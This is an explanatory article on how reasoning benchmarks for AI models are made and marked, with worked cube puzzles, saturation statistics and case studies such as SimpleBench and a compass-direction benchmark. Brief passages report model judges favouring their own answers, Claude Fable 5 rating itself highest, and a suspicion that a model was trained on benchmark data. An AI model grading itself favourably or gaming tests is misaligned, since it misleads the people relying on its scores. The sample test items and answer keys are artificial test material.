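# Hand-written and generated benchmark questions for testing reasoning models

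## Benchmark questions and the ways they are made

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models. It usually has a set of questions, an answer key, a rule for deciding whether a model's reply matches the key, and a score, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and the scores also influence purchasing guidelines and the checks that companies run before release. Researchers rarely audit what the scores measure, which prompted *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark.

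A benchmark question might describe a large cube made of 64 small cubes, four along each edge. Someone paints the outside of the large cube red and then takes it apart. The question asks how many small cubes have red paint on exactly two faces. Those cubes lie along the twelve edges of the large cube, and each edge has two of them, because the corner cubes have paint on three faces. The answer key therefore lists 24. A reply that ends in 24 scores one point, and any other reply scores zero.

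*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the reply matches the answer key exactly.

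Most models that now take such tests are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares models with and without these steps on a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and then forced each clue to fit. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The written steps, known as a chain of thought, use extra computing power each time someone uses the model. On the cube question, a reasoning model might sort the small cubes into corners, edges, faces and interior, count each group, and then give a total.

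### One answer that a program can check

Marking normally covers only the final answer and ignores the steps before it. A model can therefore get credit for reaching the correct answer by faulty steps, but marking needs no judge. Exact matching was the most common metric in the review by Bean and colleagues, where 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for at least some questions and 40.7% used nothing else.

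Long or loosely worded replies can instead be marked by a person, which is slow, or by a second language model. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gathers evidence that model judges favour answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves, change their verdicts from run to run, and tend to give credit to wrong replies when they have no reference answer. Exact matching rejects many correct answers because their wording differs from the key, though whole-number answers mostly avoid this problem.

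*KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions with official human error rates, used a language model to mark replies. For the 227 of its 339 core questions whose answer is a whole number, a few simple rules could also extract the final number from a reply and compare it with the key. The rules and the model judge agreed on 99.31% of the replies where both gave a verdict, which suggests that the judge adds little when the rules can find an answer. However, the rules found a final answer in only 74% of the 95,072 replies, so questions with checkable answers also need a set answer format.

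Benchmark makers have simple ways to grade answers automatically. In Vals AI's run of *GPQA Diamond*, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, the prompt requires the model to end with a set sentence naming one of four lettered options, and a short search pattern extracts the letter. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model submits a small piece of code that returns the answer and scores either 1 point or 0.

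### Four ways to make a question

A person composes each hand-written question individually and works out its answer. FrontierMath is a large-scale example, with hundreds of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve.

A program-generated question comes from code that fills in a template (a question with blanks) or draws random parameters, and also computes the answer. For the painted cube, the template could leave blank the number n of small cubes along each edge. The answer is 12(n − 2), so a program could print a thousand versions in a moment. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 such generators, each with a difficulty setting, for subjects from algebra and geometry to logic and common games.

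A model-written question is one that a language model writes on instruction, such as a request for twenty puzzles about painted cubes, usually along with its answer. In *BenchBench* (2026), which tests how well language models design benchmarks, each model receives quotas for topics, question formats, difficulty and the share of questions meant to cause a model to make mistakes. After each batch, a count shows which quotas remain unfilled, and the model writes more questions to fill them.

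The last method starts from a hand-written question, called the seed question, and makes variants by changing its wording, its numbers or one of its conditions. In one variant of the cube question, the painter leaves the bottom of the large cube bare. The eight non-corner cubes along the bottom edges now have one red face instead of two, the four bottom corners have two instead of three, and the answer falls from 24 to 20. For *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), three people adapted 152 seed questions from earlier work into 181 new ones. For example, they turned a question about what would have to change for a person to get a loan into one about what would keep a customer with a bank. GPT-4o then wrote 224 more questions, which the three people filtered.

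As that example suggests, benchmarks often combine these methods. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% included questions that the authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused material from existing benchmarks, and 31.2% included questions from language models. Only about a third relied on a single source. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) similarly sorts attempts to rebuild older benchmarks into those that use rules, language models, human effort or some combination.

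Comparing the methods requires four terms. The construct is the ability that a benchmark's makers want to measure, such as spatial reasoning. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. For example, a model that has memorised the formula 12(n − 2) could do well on painted-cube questions with little spatial reasoning. Coverage is how much of the construct's range of problems the questions sample. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual danger as a test that includes only the part that is easy to measure. Contamination is a model's exposure, before or during the test, to the questions, their answers or close copies of them.

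### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores differ by no more than chance could explain and are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, because a better model may still score clearly higher.

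Their index starts from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the amount by which luck in the choice of questions could shift it:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

Here n is the number of questions. The inner square root deliberately treats a test of 100 questions as though it had 10, so that size alone does not decide the result. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by SE. It equals 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to SE.

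On GPQA's science questions, for example, Vals AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place on 1 September 2026 with 95.45% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in fifth with 93.94%, a difference of three questions out of 198. SE is 0.084, R is 0.18 and the index is 0.97, well inside the band that Akhtar and colleagues label very high. Without the discount, all 198 questions would count in full and the index would be 0.64, which they would call moderate. Three questions is still a small margin for ranking models, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases.

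Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. GPQA had lasted unusually well. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host Anson Ho said that most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said that GPQA came out at the end of 2023 and became saturated in the winter of 2025. He credited its long life to the expensive process of having experts review and attempt one another's questions. FrontierMath took its makers great effort but saturated faster once models improved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier early in 2026, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the model's successor scored 88% within the same year.

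A saturated benchmark cannot rank the leading models, but it may still measure weaker ones well. Burnham argued that even a test that models max out on the day of its release is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

### The old recipe and four ways out of it

Reasoning benchmarks have typically used text-only questions that take an expert hours at most, have answers that are easy to mark, and are answered better by human experts than by models. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 5 May 2026), Burnham argues that this combination is now obsolete in science, mathematics and coding, and that a new benchmark has to give up at least one of the four features.

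Some benchmark questions use pictures or objects instead of text. Burnham judged that visual and spatial reasoning lagged behind text reasoning but was improving quickly, and cited an informal test with furniture parts and an instruction manual on which the top models scored around 40%.

Giving up the short time span means using longer tasks. Burnham was wary of one established type, which fills a model's input with data and requires the model to keep track of it, because Claude Mythos had just scored 80% on a benchmark of this type where earlier scores were under 40%. He preferred long sequences of games, in which a player has to improve from one game to the next, and very large software projects, such as writing a C compiler as efficient as those in common use.

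Giving up easy marking does the most harm, because the answers then need judges, who are inconsistent. Burnham suggested using judges who already assess people's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official markers graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants', and he could imagine similar arrangements for law review articles, conference papers and short-story contests.

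The remaining option is to aim above what human experts can do. Marking can still be automatic if nobody has solved the problems but a program can check the solutions. Epoch AI had already built one benchmark of this kind, and in September 2026 it added another, FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August and all stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster, also belong here because they have no maximum score.

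The essay is less useful for writing short trick questions. Models had nearly reached the average human score on SimpleBench, a benchmark of such questions, and Burnham expected these questions to serve mainly as a check on claims that AI is infallible. The plain version of the painted cube question follows the old recipe in every way, so by his argument it should no longer separate the strongest models. A version that used a photograph of the cube half taken apart, but kept the same kind of numerical answer, would depart from the recipe only in its first ingredient.

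Time pressure affects the choice of method. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* notes that it is getting harder to devise hard questions with clean, simple answers, the kind a program can mark. Writing questions by hand is also slow, and a set that takes six months to write may be saturated by the time it appears. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) says interest in automatic generation is growing because people struggle to write questions fast enough to keep up with the models, or to replace questions before models overfit to them.

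It is much less clear whether generated questions last any longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, while the 14 benchmarks built on templates did not differ significantly from the 46 that were not. Fully synthetic benchmarks showed little saturation, but they were also recent, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated whatever their origin. Larger test sets were also less saturated, but this is weaker evidence for mass production than it seems, because part of the result comes from how the index is calculated. The standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so for the same gap between models, a longer test comes out as less saturated.

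## The argument for a small hand-written set

Someone builds a 3 by 3 by 3 cube out of 27 unit cubes, then removes the middle cube of the top face and one of the four cubes that touch it on that face. What is the surface area of the solid that remains?

The intact cube has six faces of nine squares each, 54 in all. The middle cube of the top face has one exposed square and touches five other cubes, so removing it loses one square and uncovers five, a gain of four. The second cube, in the middle of a top edge, has two exposed squares and touches four cubes, so removing it gains two. Adding both gains to 54 gives 60, but the two removed cubes touched each other, so each gain wrongly includes a square on the other cube. Subtracting those two squares gives a surface area of 58.

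Counting the pairs of touching cubes gives the same answer. The intact cube has 54 such pairs, 18 in each of three directions. Taking out the middle cube breaks five of them, and taking out its neighbour breaks three more, which leaves 46. The remaining 25 cubes have 6 × 25 = 150 faces. Each touching pair hides two faces, so 150 − 2 × 46 = 58 are exposed.

Every step towards 60 is sensible, so a reply of 60 suggests that the solver handled each removal correctly but forgot that the first one changed the conditions for the second. The argument for a small hand-written set is that a few dozen questions like this can reveal weaknesses that a much larger but less careful set would obscure. That argument has five premises, each of which faces a serious objection, and the requirement that questions be new conflicts with the requirement that they be public.

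### An author can aim at one ability

The cube question uses two touching cubes because their contact makes the problem hard. If the second cube came from the middle of the bottom face instead, the wording would barely change, but adding the two gains would give the correct answer, 62. A person writing one question at a time can make this kind of choice for each one, and can arrange for the most likely mistake to produce a recognisable number.

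However, almost no question needs only one ability. The cube question also tests reading and arithmetic, and a model can avoid picturing the solid by giving each small cube three coordinates and counting the touching pairs. A correct answer might then reflect careful bookkeeping. A similar shortcut appears in *Spatial-IQ* (2026), which tests separate spatial skills, including counting the objects in a stacked scene where some are hidden. Both people and models did better on densely packed scenes. When a stack nearly fills a box, the solver can count the few gaps and subtract them from the number of objects that would fill it.

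Wrong answers are easier to interpret than right ones, which partly answers the objection. When the counting task in *Spatial-IQ* had five answer choices, every model scored between 19.5% and 20.7%, about what guessing would give, while people scored 86.2%. But the models, which included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made consistent errors and favoured particular wrong answers depending on the task, whereas people showed no significant preference. Newer models may well do better, but a consistent error gives a researcher something to investigate. If a model answers 60 to the cube question and makes the matching mistake on five others, it probably mishandles removals that affect each other. Scattered wrong numbers would suggest a more general problem.

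### A model cannot have memorised a new question

A model released before a question was written cannot have trained on it. SimpleBench, the best-known small set of everyday reasoning questions, depends on this. Its author is Philip, who runs the video channel AI Explained. An early version of the Simple Bench site described the questions as "fully private" and vetted by people with doctorates in several fields. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, the SimpleBench paper, groups them into reasoning about space and time, social intelligence, and trick questions. The online magazine Freethink reported one question about vegetables on a plate, where the solver has to realise that they fall off when nothing holds them in place.

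Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a benchmark of 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, scored by averaging five runs. The standard prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer". This is a useful hint, because the catch in these questions is usually that the literal arithmetic doesn't account for how the world works.

Top scores on SimpleBench have roughly doubled since the benchmark began. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 41.7% on an early SimpleBench leaderboard. In June 2026 Claude Fable overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for first place, with 81.9% to Gemini's 79.6%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% on 8 September. Both scores are above the human average of 83.7%. Memorised answers are unlikely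 to explain a rise this large, since most of the questions have stayed private.

The comparison with people is much weaker than the comparison between old and new models. The human average comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, who each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers for 213 questions, or about one per question. Fable 5.1's lead over the human average is roughly six questions, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra Pro is about one attempt out of the 1,065 that each model makes over five runs. The scores show that the best models are no longer clearly worse than ordinary people on these questions, but little else.

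The main objection to the premise is that rewording a problem does not make it new. Finding the surface area of a block with missing cubes is an old school exercise, and a model has probably met hundreds of examples. In the comments on *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, a blog post by the programmer ezyang, a reader reported that OpenAI's o1 was the first chatbot they tested that could make 24 out of 5, 5, 5 and 1. The solution is 5 × (5 − 1/5), and the puzzle is familiar to players of the card game 24, so a model that solves it may have worked out the answer or seen it before.

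An author can meet this objection by putting the new part in the step that decides the answer. A model that remembers the rule for one missing cube and applies it twice gets 60. But the question may not stay new after its first use, because the company whose model received it may have a copy.

### One checkable answer removes the judge

*SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about images, uses two formats. In one, the model chooses among four options and replies with a single digit. In the other, it answers in two to four sentences, and a second language model, described in its prompt as "a strict evaluator", compares the reply with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0. The second format gives the model no options to choose from, but the score also depends on the judge.

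In *The Ed-o-meter*, Yau (2026) tested 17 models on 28 everyday tasks he had chosen himself and had Claude Fable 5 rate the quality of the replies. Fable 5 gave its own replies 9.3 out of 10, and gave 8.6 or 8.7 to the models it judged independently. Its replies may have been better, but its own ratings are not enough to establish that.

Anyone can check a reply to the cube question against the correct answer, 58, but a model can reach that answer through faulty steps. If it removes the middle cube and forgets about the second one, it gets 54 + 4 = 58 and scores a point. The question's author can fix this by making the second cube the one directly beneath the first, at the centre of the whole block. The hole is then two cubes deep, the surface area is 62, and the obvious mistakes all give other numbers.

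| How the solver works | Second cube beside the first, on the top face | Second cube directly beneath the first |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 58 | 62 |
| Treats the two removals separately | 60 | 64 |
| Forgets the second removal | 58 | 58 |
| Forgets the first removal | 56 | 60 |

The flaw took one short calculation to find and one changed phrase to fix, which is a good argument for writing questions slowly. It also suggests that an author should list the likely wrong methods before choosing the numbers.

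Requiring one checkable answer doesn't limit an author to puzzles. In an informal test from Burnham's May 2026 essay for Epoch AI, staff at a team retreat ordered a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave AI models the instruction manual. For each part, the models had to name the step in which it is first used. This is an ordinary practical task, and every answer is a step number. The top models scored around 40%. Burnham had no strong human baseline, only light experiments suggesting that people can do the task in well under half an hour. He thought that one person having fun for a week could still make an interesting benchmark, at least when the task involves more than text.

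Epoch AI published a larger furniture benchmark on 23 September 2026. According to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a Chinese news item, it has 60 photographs of IKEA furniture that someone assembled wrongly on purpose, and the model must find the mistake by comparing the photograph with the instructions. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found it about 80% of the time, while the best model of November 2025 managed 28%. GPT-6 Astra's median time was about three minutes, too slow to help someone during assembly. The rise from 28% to 80% measures progress, but the difference between the 40% in May and the 80% in September does not, because finding a mistake in a photograph is a different task from matching parts to steps.

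Neither report gives a human score for the September test. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does give one for a larger benchmark, which asks multiple-choice questions about videos of furniture assembly, such as which parts connect and in what order. People answered more than 94% correctly and the best of two dozen AI systems about 41%, according to a radio station's summary (101.5 The Fox, *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*). Those systems included GPT-5, so the result is about models from before the recent jump. A human baseline takes little work to collect for a small set, and without one a reader cannot tell whether a score of 40% reflects a weak model or a badly printed manual.

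### Readers can inspect every question

Anyone who doubts the answer 58 can check it with a pencil or 27 sugar cubes. A careful reader could check a set of thirty questions this way in an afternoon and raise specific objections. For example, the reader might ask whether "surface area" includes the face on which the solid rests. The author can answer, change the wording and run the question again. A reader is unlikely to check ten thousand questions this way, and one who samples fifty has to trust the rest.

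However, developers can train on any question that everyone can read. To keep its questions new, SimpleBench makes only a small sample public, which *Simple Bench Public* reproduces. One sample question describes ice cubes going into a frying pan minute by minute, gives an average, and asks how many whole cubes are left. The question looks like arithmetic, but the pan is hot enough to fry an egg, so the answer is zero. The sample shows the style of the benchmark, but for the other questions readers have to rely on the author and the people who vetted them.

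Someone who writes a small set can test the models before publishing the questions, then publish them with every reply and write new ones for the next round of models. This works only because the set is small. Replacing a few dozen questions takes days or weeks, whereas replacing hundreds of research-level problems could take a year. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because they come from different questions, so a rise from 50% to 70% might mean only that the second batch was easier. Running an old model on the new questions would show how much easier they were, but only while that model remains available.

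### A few clear failures refute a claim of reliability

Small hand-written sets are good for supporting counterexample claims but usually bad for supporting rate claims. A counterexample claim, such as "the model answered 60 to the cube question", needs one recorded reply and a correct answer key. A rate claim, such as "the model gets 12% of such questions wrong", needs a definition of "such questions" and a fair sample of them.

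Few people who call a model reliable mean that it is always right, so it is fairer to treat reliability as a maximum error rate, for example one in a thousand on school-level spatial questions. Suppose an author writes twenty such questions without checking how any model answers them. If errors are independent, a model that met this standard would have about a 2% chance of making any errors and roughly a one-in-a-million chance of making three or more. Three errors would therefore refute the claim, though twenty questions are too few to show whether the true error rate is 5% or 30%.

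Success on a small set is much weaker evidence than failure. A model that fails one question in ten still has a 12% chance of answering all twenty questions correctly. The confidence interval around a score, which is wider when there are fewer questions, measures this uncertainty more precisely.

This reasoning assumes that the author did not choose the questions because a model failed them, but authors often do. ezyang recommends adding a task to a personal benchmark only if a leading model got it wrong. If a model errs once in a thousand questions, an author who tries 3,000 and keeps only the failures can expect to end up with three. Those failures still refute the claim that the model is always right, but they don't count against the weaker and more realistic claim unless the author reports how many questions they tried. Selection also distorts comparisons, because a model used to filter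 the questions will look worse on the final set than a rival that is equally good overall.

The best reply is to record everything, including the questions that models answered correctly and the number of attempts. Attempts matter because the same model can be right on one run and wrong on the next, so a single run can hide that it is unreliable on an easy question. In AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a writer asked Claude Fable to explain a joke that depended on reading an exclamation mark as a factorial sign. Fable missed the point, Gemini got it, and OpenAI's Sol got it on some trials and not on others. The writer took the miss as a sign of confirmation bias in earlier praise of Fable. That is reasonable, but one failure would be a poor reason to rank Gemini above Fable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top five models scored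 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a related group right.

### Do trick questions matter in practice?

Burnham accepts that these failures exist. He told Epoch AI's readers that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got his favourite GSM8K question wrong, and that some models advise people to walk to a nearby car wash to have their car cleaned. He compares such errors to human cognitive biases, which mostly come from not thinking carefully, and notes that people get the GSM8K question wrong too. These cases seemed to him to be getting harder to find. He also suspected that they had limited practical relevance, because a model that made such an error during a larger task would probably catch it later.

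Whether a mistake gets noticed probably depends on the task. Someone who walks to the car wash discovers on arrival that the car is still at home. But if someone asks how much material will cover the block of cubes and is told 60 instead of 58, neither that person nor the model has a reason to check the answer. Burnham did not test the suspicion. Testing it would mean hiding the same traps inside longer tasks and counting how many errors remain at the end.

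His view that such cases are getting rarer fits some areas better than others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports a journalist's own tests, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's best models had failed. The journalist still judged their geometric reasoning to be about as good as a young child's. Both models now have successors, and given the September furniture scores, that assessment may already be too harsh.

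Another answer to Burnham is to collect failures from real work instead of inventing traps, and this is the main case for a personal test set. ezyang argues that the popular coding benchmarks of early 2025 came from programming contests, teaching exercises and bug fixes, which cover only a small part of what people want from a coding assistant. The post takes its approach from a benchmark by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who took nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with language models and marks most of them by running the code the model writes. If a model fails one of those tests, the failure matters to at least one person. ezyang does not mind if models eventually pass every test, because that means they have become more useful for ezyang's own work.

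Personal relevance also has a drawback. In one of ezyang's tasks, a model must rewrite a program so that it turns a recording of a terminal session into plain-text frames. Models have some discretion over when to start a new frame, and the first attempt did not match the original program's behaviour. An instruction about grouping frames fixed that, but ezyang left it out, reasoning that a good model should not need it. The task therefore partly tests whether a model guesses what ezyang wants. That is reasonable when ezyang is choosing a tool, but it would be hard to defend in a public ranking.

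Some authors openly admit that their tests support only weak conclusions. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes testing new models for a couple of years by asking each to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as code. He calls this "probably the world's stupidest benchmark". The task has no answer key, so anyone comparing models this way has to judge the drawings by eye.

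Yau's personal set of 28 tasks is more useful to him for ruling out models that fail tasks he cares about than for ranking models. GLM-5.3 passed all 28, and eight other models tied at 96%, each missing one task. Yau ran every task once and warns that the intervals around the scores are wide. One lucky or unlucky reply could have changed the winner, and errors in his automatic checkers were enough to reverse the safety ranking. A full run costs about $30, so he can repeat it to find out which failures recur.

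## Questions generated by a program

A program can replace a few dozen benchmark questions in seconds, while an author writing them by hand needs days or weeks. The author writes the rules for generating a question only once, and the program can reuse them as often as needed. These rules must cover how to choose the values that vary, fill in the template, work out the answer, discard unusable results and control the difficulty.

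### A generator for the cube question

A template can describe a 3 by 3 by 3 block of unit cubes, list the positions of the removed cubes, and ask for the surface area of what remains. Three coordinates from 1 to 3 give each cube's column, row and layer. The author sets the number of removals, for example three, and the program draws that many positions at random. It might draw (1, 1, 1), a corner; (2, 1, 1), its neighbour along a bottom edge; and (2, 2, 1), the middle of the bottom face. It then inserts these positions into the template.

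To work out the answer, the program goes through the remaining cubes and checks whether the next cube in each of the three directions is still there. This finds every touching pair exactly once, and the pair-counting method from the hand-worked answer then gives the area:

area = 6 × cubes − 2 × touching pairs

In the example, 24 cubes and 44 touching pairs remain, so the area is 6 × 24 − 2 × 44 = 56. The same code works for any size of block and any set of removals. The program can also compute the most likely wrong answer. A solver who treats the removals separately starts from 54, adds 0 for the corner cube, 2 for the edge cube and 4 for the face cube, and gets 60. The program can record 60 as a sign of that mistake.

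Random draws also produce bad questions. If the program removes only the cube at the very centre, the formula gives 60, because it includes the walls of the sealed hole, while someone who measures only the outside gets 54. If the program removes the three cubes that share a face with a corner cube, the corner cube comes loose, and it is unclear whether it still belongs to the solid. The author has to foresee such cases and either add a check for each or word the template to cover them.

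Duplicates are harder to spot. There are 351 ways to remove two cubes from the block, but only 20 are different if rotations and mirror images count as the same shape. Before any filtering, the 351 pairs have five possible answers, and 58 is correct for 138 of them, so a model that always answered 58 would score 39%. The program can prevent this by drawing questions until each answer is equally common.

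The question is a trap only when the two removed cubes touch, which happens in 54 of the 351 possible pairs. In the other 297, a solver who treats the removals separately gets the right answer, so this wrong method would succeed on 85% of the questions from a purely random generator. A person writing the question puts the two cubes side by side on purpose, but a generator's author has to add a rule that rejects pairs that don't touch.

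Difficulty is easy to adjust in principle. There are about 75 million ways to remove six cubes from a 4 by 4 by 4 block, and a larger block or more removals make the counting longer. But a model that tracks coordinates then just has more of them to track, and may not have to picture anything more complicated.

### Two sets of questions about compass directions

Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, tested eight language models on cardinal directions with two very different sets of questions. They drafted the small set of 100 questions with ChatGPT, edited them, corrected the answers where necessary, and made north, south, east and west equally common as answers. One question asks which way you are facing as you watch the sun set. Because ChatGPT drafted the questions, the set is not purely hand-written, but it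 is small enough for Cohn and Blackwell to check every item.

Writing a large set by hand seemed impractical, so a program generated the questions from six templates. Each template puts a person on one side of something and asks where that thing, or something near it, is.

| Template | Scene | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Walking along the shore of a lake: where is the lake? | Opposite the side named |
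| T2 | The same, but the person turns round and heads back | Opposite the side named |
| T3 | Walking along the side of a park: where is the bandstand at its centre? | Opposite the side named |
| T4 | Walking along one side of a road: where is the road? | Opposite the side named |
| T5 | Walking along the shore of an island: where is the sea? | The side named |
| T6 | The same, but the person turns round and heads back | The side named |

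The side can be any of eight compass directions, from north to north-west, and the person can move along it in two directions, which makes 16 pairs. The program combines these with ten ways of moving, including hiking, driving and unicycling, and six grammatical persons (I, we, you, he, she and they). The total is 6 × 16 × 10 × 6 = 5,760 questions.

The direction of travel, the way of moving and the grammatical person never affect the answer. Without these variations, the 5,760 questions reduce to 48 problems, and two short rules solve all of them.

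In 2024 every model scored above 80% on the small set. Scores on the large set ranged from 25% to 59.5%, with the highest from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of the gap comes from guessing, because the small set has four possible answers and the large one has eight. A standard correction subtracts the score that guessing would give and divides by the difference between 100% and that score. After this correction, 80% on the small set becomes 73% and 59.5% on the large set becomes 54%, so the weakest model on the small set did much better than the strongest on the large one.

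The rest of the gap doesn't show that generated questions are harder. Cohn and Blackwell judged that 16 of the small questions needed only general knowledge, and every model answered all of these correctly. They also chose the six templates partly because GPT models had done badly on them in informal trials, so the questions generated from them have the same selection problem as a personal collection of model failures.

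Only one question in the small set was marked wrong for all eight models. It describes a stadium whose entrance faces north, with a VIP section on the left, and asks which direction the section is in. Every model answered west, but the answer key gives east. East is correct for someone walking in through the entrance and west for someone looking out, so the models' answer is at least as reasonable as the key's. The ambiguity remained even though the 100 questions had been carefully edited.

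A year later, Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, repeated the large test with newer models and reported on 28 in all. They concentrated on the large set because most models now scored 90% or more on the small one. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, came first with 92%. A program can write extra questions at almost no cost, but testing models on them takes money and time. A single run of o1 cost $458, about eight cents a question, and DeepSeek R1 would need more than 48 hours to answer all the questions one after another.

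### How irrelevant wording changed the scores

The large set combines every template with every way of moving and every person, so each of the ten ways of moving appears in the same 576 questions. Because only the way of moving changes, any difference between a model's scores on hiking and driving must come from that word, apart from random variation between runs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the person was walking or hiking and worst when they were unicycling, racing or driving. It also did worse with "she is" than with "he is", which Cohn and Blackwell read as a possible slight gender bias. Even o1 did best on hiking, perhaps because texts about hiking mention compass directions more often. The 2024 tests had found little difference between ways of moving, but accuracy was highest when the question addressed the reader as "you".

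The errors were also lopsided. GPT-4 Turbo answered east 212 times when the correct answer was west, and never made the reverse mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered north for south 138 times and south for north only ten times. Other models had the opposite bias, and the two researchers had no good explanation. A model that applied the same rule to every direction would not have produced this pattern.

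### One faulty template, 960 faulty questions

A question from the road template, T4, might describe someone walking east along the south side of an east-west road and ask in which direction the road is. The answer key gives north. But the question could also be about the direction the road runs, so "east-west" is a natural reply, although the prompt allowed only one of the eight compass directions. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledged the ambiguity in 2024 and suggested asking for the road's direction relative to the person.

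In the 2024 results, the road template accounted for 368 of the 628 questions that no model answered correctly and for 1,595 of the 1,762 replies in the wrong format. An ambiguity in a hand-written question affects only that question, but the ambiguity in this template affected 960 questions, a sixth of the 5,760 in the test.

The damage from the faulty road template is easier to see in 2025, when the best models made few other errors. OpenAI's o1 scored 55% on road questions but 92% overall, so it must have answered about 99% of the questions from the other five templates correctly. Apart from the road questions, the test was already saturated, although the overall score seemed to leave some room for improvement.

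GPT-4.5 answered every road question incorrectly and every question from the other five templates correctly, for an overall score of about 83%. Cohn and Blackwell called these results suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on their benchmark. They thought the road template's wording could not fully explain the low scores on road questions, but they had not tested a reworded version.

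The score of zero on road questions is weak evidence for their suspicion, because a model that had learned the answer key would have learned the road answers too. In 91% of cases, GPT-4.5 answered with the direction the road ran, which was 90 degrees off, and its other replies repeated the road's description, such as "north-south". Misreading the question in one consistent way would produce this pattern.

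The perfect score on the other 4,800 questions is harder to explain. The model may have seen the questions, practised on similar ones from the same templates, or simply been able to do the task, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The data had been available since 2024, and one of the researchers had used three of the templates as examples in talks. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on these questions, even though it was not a reasoning model. But o1 also came close to a perfect score, and two short rules are enough to get one.

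A question's wording can also be ambiguous even when the code that computes its answer is correct. In one task in Visual Geometry Bench, a collection of text-only geometry questions with program-checked answers, a cube is repeatedly cut in half and the model must list the pieces that share a face with a given piece. A sample question gives the order of the cuts as "z → y → x → x → z (repeating)". The key lists nine pieces, which is correct if the cycle has five cuts, with two z cuts in a row each time it repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the last z as the start of the next cycle and used a cycle of four. It listed six pieces, which is correct on that reading, and GPT-5 gave the same six. The printed question also names a different piece from the one in the key and both replies.

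### Four generated benchmarks compared

Other generators cover a much wider range of problems. *SnorkelSpatial* (Snorkel AI) describes a square board with a few particles on it, lists a series of moves and turns, and asks where something ended up or which way it faces. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures for twelve tasks, such as unfolding a cube or counting the cubes in a stack from views of its sides. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks, from simple arithmetic to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between pegs. *Chess Puzzles* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives chess positions as text and asks for the best move.

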